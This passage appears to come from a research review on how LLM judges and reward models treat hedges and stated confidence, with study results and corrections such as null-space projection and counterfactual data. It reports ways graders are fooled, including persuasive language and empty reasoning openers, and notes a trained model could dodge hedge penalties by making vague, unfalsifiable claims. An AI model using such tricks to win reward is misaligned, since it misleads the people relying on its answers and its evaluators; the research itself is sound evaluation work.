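| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

The training cut the rate of new mistakes by about 48% for the judge and 70% for the reward model. It lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by about four points, though the reward model improved slightly on three other general tests.

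But both graders ended up more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A grader that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. GPT-4o added the features only to wrong answers, so the graders probably learned to treat them as signs of a wrong answer. The benchmark rewards this shortcut because its assertiveness test always puts the more confident wording on the worse answer, so a judge could get a perfect score on that test by choosing the less assertive answer every time.

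Such a judge would fail the invariance standard and mark down good answers for justified confidence. Swapping the edits to make the better answer more assertive would reveal the problem.

### When the judge has to measure hedging

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how stable LLM judges' ratings of hedging are. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, either classified each response to a political question as hedged or not, or rated its hedging from 1 to 5. The definition of hedging included caveats and opposing arguments as well as hedging words.

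The researchers repeated the same request ten times. They also challenged the ratings for up to ten turns, for example by claiming that other reviewers disagreed. On the five-point scale, they generally counted only changes of at least two points. The table shows how often the ratings changed, averaged over the nine judges.

| Test | Hedged or not | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical request repeated | 0.1% | 0.0% |
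| Mild doubt | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| Counterargument | 30.1% | 11.3% |
| Three reviewers said to disagree | 54.0% | 31.6% |
| Persuasion by another model | 64.0% | 71.9% |

The last row is high partly because three models each tried to change the rating, and one success was enough.

When nobody challenged them, the judges were almost perfectly consistent in deciding whether a text was hedged, more so than on any other task in the study. When challenged, GPT-5.2 kept its verdict 88.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 12.5%, averaged over all the kinds of challenge.

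The direction of the changes depended on the scale. With two categories, 87.5% of the changes were toward "hedged", while on the five-point scale only 27.8% were toward more hedging. *Jagged Judges* suggests that a judge can drift gradually on a five-point scale but has to flip its verdict when there are only two categories. The starting verdicts also matter, because a response already classified as hedged can only move the other way. Whether judges appear to see too much or too little hedging could therefore depend on the response format.

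Most judges grade an answer once and never face an objection, so the near-zero rates for repeated requests matter more for ordinary grading. But the hedging task had no correct ratings to compare with, so the study can't show whether the first ratings were right or whether the challenges improved them. Researchers who use an LLM to measure hedging should compare a sample of its ratings with people's, even if it gives the same rating every time.

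### What a sound adversarial test needs

Some studies deliberately try to mislead judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive language raised the scores of wrong mathematics solutions across 14 judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning openers with no content could lead judges to wrongly approve responses, and that training a judge on augmented data substantially reduced the problem. For judges that assess answers about images, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how much harm it did.

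A test of discourse markers should keep the content of each answer fixed and add the marker to right and wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy can hide a large effect. When answers came with plausible explanations, the judges that Cai and colleagues tested rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often, but their overall accuracy fell by less than two points because they also accepted more right answers.

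People should check that the edited answers keep their meaning and read naturally, since faulty templates caused at least part of the apparent hedging penalty in the PolyJudge-Uncertain pilot. They should also check that each edited answer contains the intended marker. Yin and colleagues manually reviewed 50 of their confidence examples and approved them, yet the "hedged" answer printed in their paper contains no hedge. A second language model is a poor substitute for human review because it may share the judge's bias.

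The final test should use phrasings not used to develop the grader or any correction. A grader trained to ignore "I think" may still penalise "as far as I can tell". A correction can also fail on whole categories of bias that its training did not cover. Yin and colleagues tested a bias detector trained on four biases, including length and position. It helped all three of their judges resist invented citations, which were new to it, but none resist confident wording. On confident wording, two judges became slightly less accurate, by five or six questions out of 500.

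Each marker needs a neutral control edit of equal length. For "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the control could be "To answer the question that you asked". If the hedge lowers a reward by 2 points and the control lowers it by 0.5, the expression of doubt accounts for only 1.5 points of the penalty.

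## Corrections and how well they hold up

A correction for a grader's reaction to hedges should remove the bias, preserve the grader's accuracy, and work on answers and phrases that its developers did not use to build it. No published method clearly does all three. The most successful one edits a reward model's internal representation of an answer, which almost eliminated the penalty for one hedge with little loss of accuracy, but nobody has used the corrected reward models to train a chatbot. Warning LLM judges about the bias is much less effective, and researchers have tried some of the more promising remedies only on other biases, such as a preference for long answers.

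### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The easiest remedy is to change the judge's prompt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports two attempts with Llama-3-70B. One added a warning about epistemic markers (hedges and boosters): "The epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The other had the judge write out its reasoning before its verdict.

| Judge's task | Original prompt | Warning | Reasoning |
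|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer, plain | 94.8% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Accepts a right answer, hedged | 91.8% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Picks the correct response, both plain | 88.5% | 88.3% | 94.8% |
| Picks the correct response when only that one is hedged | 72.0% | 74.1% | 87.1% |

The paper concludes that both the warning and reasoning make the judge more robust, but for correct answers this holds only in pairwise grading. There, the penalty for a hedge fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. When the judge checked one answer against a reference, the penalty rose from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

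Reasoning may have opposite effects in the two tests because only the pointwise test provides a reference answer. Without one, the judge must work out which response is right, and reasoning helps, as the higher accuracy on plain pairs shows. With a reference, reasoning may just give the judge more chances to take "I cannot provide a definitive answer" literally. With reasoning, hedges changed 14.6% of verdicts on right answers from "correct" to "incorrect", a small enough share that EMBER's refusal-like phrases could account for all the changes.

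The warning also seems to have made the judge stricter in general. It rejected 75.6% of the wrong answers that had no added markers, up from 67.9%, a difference of only about 12 answers out of 156.

The hiring benchmark's instruction to ignore hedges did little better. EMBER's warning included no instructions for handling a marker, so a concrete rule such as "If the answer names X after expressing doubt, grade it as X" might work better.

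*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with and without extended reasoning before they answered. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 10.5 points and took less than twice the computation. On the difficult chat comparisons, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. The smallest model gained only two points on those comparisons and stayed below 50%, so reasoning can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task.

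Jayarao and colleagues then tested the 4-billion-parameter model on six biases, such as a preference for longer answers and for answers that most people supposedly prefer. Its verdicts were consistent about 91% of the time on average with reasoning and about 85% without it. None of the six concerned hedges or confident wording. EMBER's results suggest that reasoning would help with hedges in pairwise comparisons, but they give no reason to expect it to help when the judge has an answer key.

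On safety questions, a detailed rubric gave higher accuracy than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%). According to Jayarao and colleagues, the safety rubrics penalise hedging, among other faults. That may be sensible where a hedge amounts to a half-hearted refusal, but a developer who reused such a rubric for factual questions would penalise expressions of doubt.

### A second model that looks for bias

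Another approach leaves the judge alone and gives it a reviewer. At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, presented the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a separate model that works as follows:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict and definitions of several biases. It writes out its reasoning and labels the verdict as biased or unbiased.
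3. If the label is "biased", the judge reads the detector's reasoning and decides again.
4. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set number of rounds.

To train the detector, Yang and colleagues altered questions to push judges toward a wrong answer. They counted a verdict as biased if the judge was right on the original question and wrong on the altered one. A larger model explained each case, and the detector was trained on about 1,670 explanations that ended in the correct label.

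The detectors were trained on the bias toward longer answers and on biases from answer order, majority opinion and emotional tone, but not on hedges. The tone test comes closest to hedging. It made the correct option sound sad or frustrated and the wrong options cheerful. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 8.5 points on this test and 37.2 points on the length test. By comparison, telling Llama 3.1 70B to avoid these biases changed its results by less than 2.5 points on every test.

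The gains on length are hard to interpret because the detector seems to do more than remove a bias. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.2% to 92.0% accuracy on mathematics questions altered to make the correct answer very short. But it was right on both the original and the altered version of only 44.0% of the questions, so it got at least 48% of the originals wrong. Removing only the length bias would have returned the judge to its accuracy on the originals, which was at most 52%. The detector probably solved many of the problems itself and passed on the answer.

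Yang and colleagues tested whether the detector had merely learned to favour short answers, using questions where the longer answer was always correct. The version trained on explanations still worked, but the version trained on labels alone failed every time.

The detector also worked on new questions. The 14-billion-parameter version raised average accuracy under length bias by 11.1 points on LLMBar and 6.8 on JudgeBench, two public tests of judges. The 8-billion-parameter version raised it by only 1.0 and 2.1. But these tests used biases the detector was trained on, and unseen biases are harder to detect. Yin and colleagues' detector failed on confident wording, which it had not seen in training. A detector for hedges would probably need its own training examples.

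### Adjusting for style by regression

A leaderboard can also keep the original verdicts and adjust for style afterwards. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, introduced *style control* in 2024. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γᵀ(x_A − x_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, x_A and x_B list the style features of their answers, and γ contains the estimated effect of each feature on the vote. The leaderboard then ranks the models by s alone. Chatbot Arena controls for length and formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists, but the same method could also control for the number of hedges.

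Suppose models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, but A's answers contain one more hedge, and each hedge lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.2. Then 0 = s_A − s_B − 0.2, so A is stronger by 0.2, and we would expect it to win 55% of comparisons if both models hedged equally.

That adjustment is fair only if A lost votes because of the hedge itself. If A hedges mostly when it is wrong, users may have been voting against the errors, and γ will include part of the errors' effect. The regression would then restore points that A lost for its mistakes. This is a realistic risk, since Zhou and colleagues found that chat models' hedged answers were right much less often than their boosted ones.

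Regression can also remove something people value. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), reward models chose the more structured version of a response 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Treating structure as a bias would ignore this strong human preference. Bridge avoids the problem because it measures only how a judge differs from people. But it needs human ratings, and it leaves shared preferences in place, though some, such as a dislike of justified doubt, may be worth removing.

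Regression is also limited because it usually estimates one average effect for all questions. Fein and colleagues tested this limitation in reward models, using a calibration method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the effect. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics questions, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. An adjustment for hedges could fail in the same way, since a hedge may be helpful in a medical answer but pointless in an arithmetic one.

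### Removing the hedge from a reward model's representation

To correct the reward models, Fein and colleagues changed their internal calculations. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the whole text as a list of numbers, or vector, h. Its last layer combines those numbers into the reward. If hedging moves h in a consistent direction, a developer can remove that direction before the last layer sees it. This is *null-space projection*, and it has four steps:

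1. Write each answer in two versions, "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …".
2. Run both through the reward model and record h at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average h of the plain versions from the average h of the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the hedge direction, p.
4. For every new answer, replace h with

h_null = h − α(pᵀh)p

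The term pᵀh measures how far h extends in the direction p. α sets how much of that to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the reward is r = h₁ − 2h₂ and a hedge always adds (1.5, 2) to h. The length of (1.5, 2) is 2.5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the results for α = 1.

| Answer | h | Reward before | h_null | Reward after |
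|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | (3, 1) | 1.0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 3.6 |
| Right, hedged | (4.5, 3) | −1.5 | (1.44, −1.08) | 3.6 |
| Wrong, plain | (1, 1) | −1.0 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.4 |
| Wrong, hedged | (2.5, 3) | −3.5 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.4 |

For the right plain answer, pᵀh = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the method subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). The wrong plain answer outscored the right hedged one before the correction, but now both right answers outscore both wrong ones. With α = 0.5, half of the 2.5-point penalty would remain, while α = 1.5 would turn it into a bonus of 1.25 points.

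In this example, the hedge shifts every answer by the same amount, so after the correction hedges no longer affect the model's scores. Real hedges shift different answers in somewhat different ways, and the method removes only the part of the shift that is common to all of them.

### Results for hedges

Fein and colleagues built the hedge direction from at least 500 examples per dataset and tested it on other questions from the same datasets. The last two columns are simple averages over the four datasets.

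| Reward model | Fall in accuracy from a hedge, before (points) | After | Hedged correct beats plain wrong, after | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 49% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 74% | 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 75% | 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 72% | 60% |

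The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to almost zero. The four newer models also began to rate the hedged version of a wrong answer above the unhedged one, in line with the ordering and calibration standards.

The corrected models still responded to hedges. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always preferred the plain version of a correct MMLU answer. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and 33.7% of the time when it had not. Fein and colleagues conclude that its preference now reflects its own uncertainty.

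Chance could produce part of that pattern. If a reward model ranked a correct answer too low, the plain version may have received an unusually low score by chance, and almost any rewording would then tend to score higher, with or without a hedge. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from the doubt it expresses.

Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers a wide range of tasks. The hedge correction lowered accuracy little, if at all. Their summary gives an average of 70.1% both before and after the correction, but the separate figures for the five models imply an average of 69.8% afterwards, mainly because the OpenAssistant model fell from 26.4% to 24.2%.

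Fein and colleagues also tested the correction on unseen text from RewardBench 2. They found 257 cases where it changed which response a reward model preferred, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty of both responses from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the others 2.40, so the correction affects more than the one opening used to build it. But overall accuracy barely changed, so the correction apparently introduced about as many errors as it fixed on this benchmark.

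Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the rewards, which matters in reinforcement learning. For one Skywork model, the hedge correction shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect on training as making the KL penalty four times stronger, so a developer who didn't rescale the rewards would get a policy that learned much less. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report such changes in scale.

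Fein and colleagues tested best-of-n only with their *length* correction. With 64 answers per question, it raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from the OpenAssistant model, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy with the other four models hardly changed. Nobody has reported how the hedge correction affects best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

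### Choosing the strength for stated confidence

The same method gave less consistent results for the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high". The table shows how α changed the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and its accuracy.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
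| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At α = 1, the correlation more than doubled for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell by almost two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues suggest that the confidence directions in the Llama-based models also contain information about whether the answer is right, so removing them completely also removes that information.

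According to the paper, the right correction strength, α, significantly improves every model, but Skywork-Llama-8B's best result, 0.353, is within the margin of error of its original 0.350. The correction therefore has no measurable benefit for this model, and the wrong α could make the model substantially worse. Choosing α well requires one set of questions with known answers to select it and a separate set to check the choice.

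### Retraining on edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by retraining them. They studied five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A vague response, such as "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health", makes many broad claims with little detail. It may contain no hedges.

To measure each bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a general preference for its style should largely cancel out, unlike in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment.

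Four reward models trained on Skywork data scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the vagueness pairs. LLM judges also chose vague responses more often than people did. These results come from 100 questions, and three of the researchers, who knew the purpose of the study, made the human judgements on vagueness.

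Formatting could explain part of the preference for vague responses. The paper's example of a vague response is a list of labelled points, while the specific response is ordinary prose, and the same reward models strongly preferred structured text. Still, the result suggests that a model in training could avoid both a penalty for hedges and the risk of error by dropping "I think" and making claims too broad to call false. Such claims would tell the reader less than an honest hedge.

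Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed a correction called *counterfactual data augmentation*. For each unwanted feature, they took 500 to 1,000 preference pairs in which neither response had it. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the model prefers it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
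|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, but the intervals for the other three biases include zero. Before retraining, the models already chose structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. Lowering those rates may have moved the models away from human preferences.

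The training examples can cause this when the added feature always marks the worse answer, as it does in JudgeBiasBench's training. If the added feature were a hedge, this training would strengthen the penalty it was meant to remove. To remove it, the training pairs would have to favour the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, as they do for numerical confidence in Leng and colleagues' PPO-M.

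### Corrections that go too far

Correcting a well-known bias can produce the opposite one, as happened with length. The developers of the newer Skywork and AllenAI reward models chose training data to prevent a preference for long answers, but the models came to penalize long mathematics solutions instead. In Fein and colleagues' test, AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a concise correct solution above a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but a long correct solution only 56.2% of the time. Null-space projection raised the second figure to 75.5%.

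On the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, however, the same model's rewards still rose with length (correlation 0.37), and the correction that helped on mathematics raised the correlation to 0.44. That may be harmless, since better answers to open-ended questions are often longer, but it shows that a model can undervalue length on one kind of task and reward it on another. A hedge correction tuned on trivia questions could likewise overcorrect on medical advice.

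Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 0.08 points for every token (a word or part of a word) in the response. The table compares training with no penalty and with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
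| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed both changes.

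A length penalty also directly penalizes hedges, because they add tokens. If "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes nine tokens, it lowers the score by about 0.7 points, even if the reward model doesn't penalize doubt. Lamparth and colleagues did not count hedges in the responses, so it is unknown how many the model dropped.

They also prove that no score on a fixed benchmark can rule out such side effects. The proof constructs four cases with the same benchmark data, reward model and correction, which differ only in the model that training starts from. The benchmark scores are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer, but the trained models differ. In one case, the correction works. In another, it improves quality but shifts a second bias. In the other two, quality falls, and in one of these the second bias also shifts. The cases are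 mathematical constructions, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

Researchers can check a correction by testing the outputs that the corrected reward model selects or produces. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two different starting models, tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without shifting another. A test of hedging should also count hedges separately in right and wrong answers.

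The table compares the main corrections on the three tests.

| Correction and what it was tested on | Removes the bias? | Preserves accuracy? | Works on unseen data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt (hedges) | Barely in pairwise grading; penalty grew in pointwise grading | Mostly | Not tested |
| Reasoning before the verdict (hedges) | Halved the pairwise penalty; made the pointwise one much larger | Improved it in pairwise grading | Not tested |
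| Reasoning before the verdict (six other biases) | Partly | Improved it | Not tested on hedges |
| Reasoning-based Bias Detector (four other biases) | Largely for length, less for the others | Improved it | Yes for new questions; not tested on hedges |
| Regression (length and formatting) | Adjusts averages, not individual verdicts | Can remove qualities people value | A similar length correction failed within prompts |
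| Null-space projection (one hedged opening) | Almost completely | Yes for ranking; reward sizes can change | Partly; no best-of-n or training test |
| Null-space projection (confidence labels) | Depends on the model and α | Ranking nearly unchanged | Not tested |
| Counterfactual data (vagueness) | Substantially | Yes | Accuracy only, on RewardBench |
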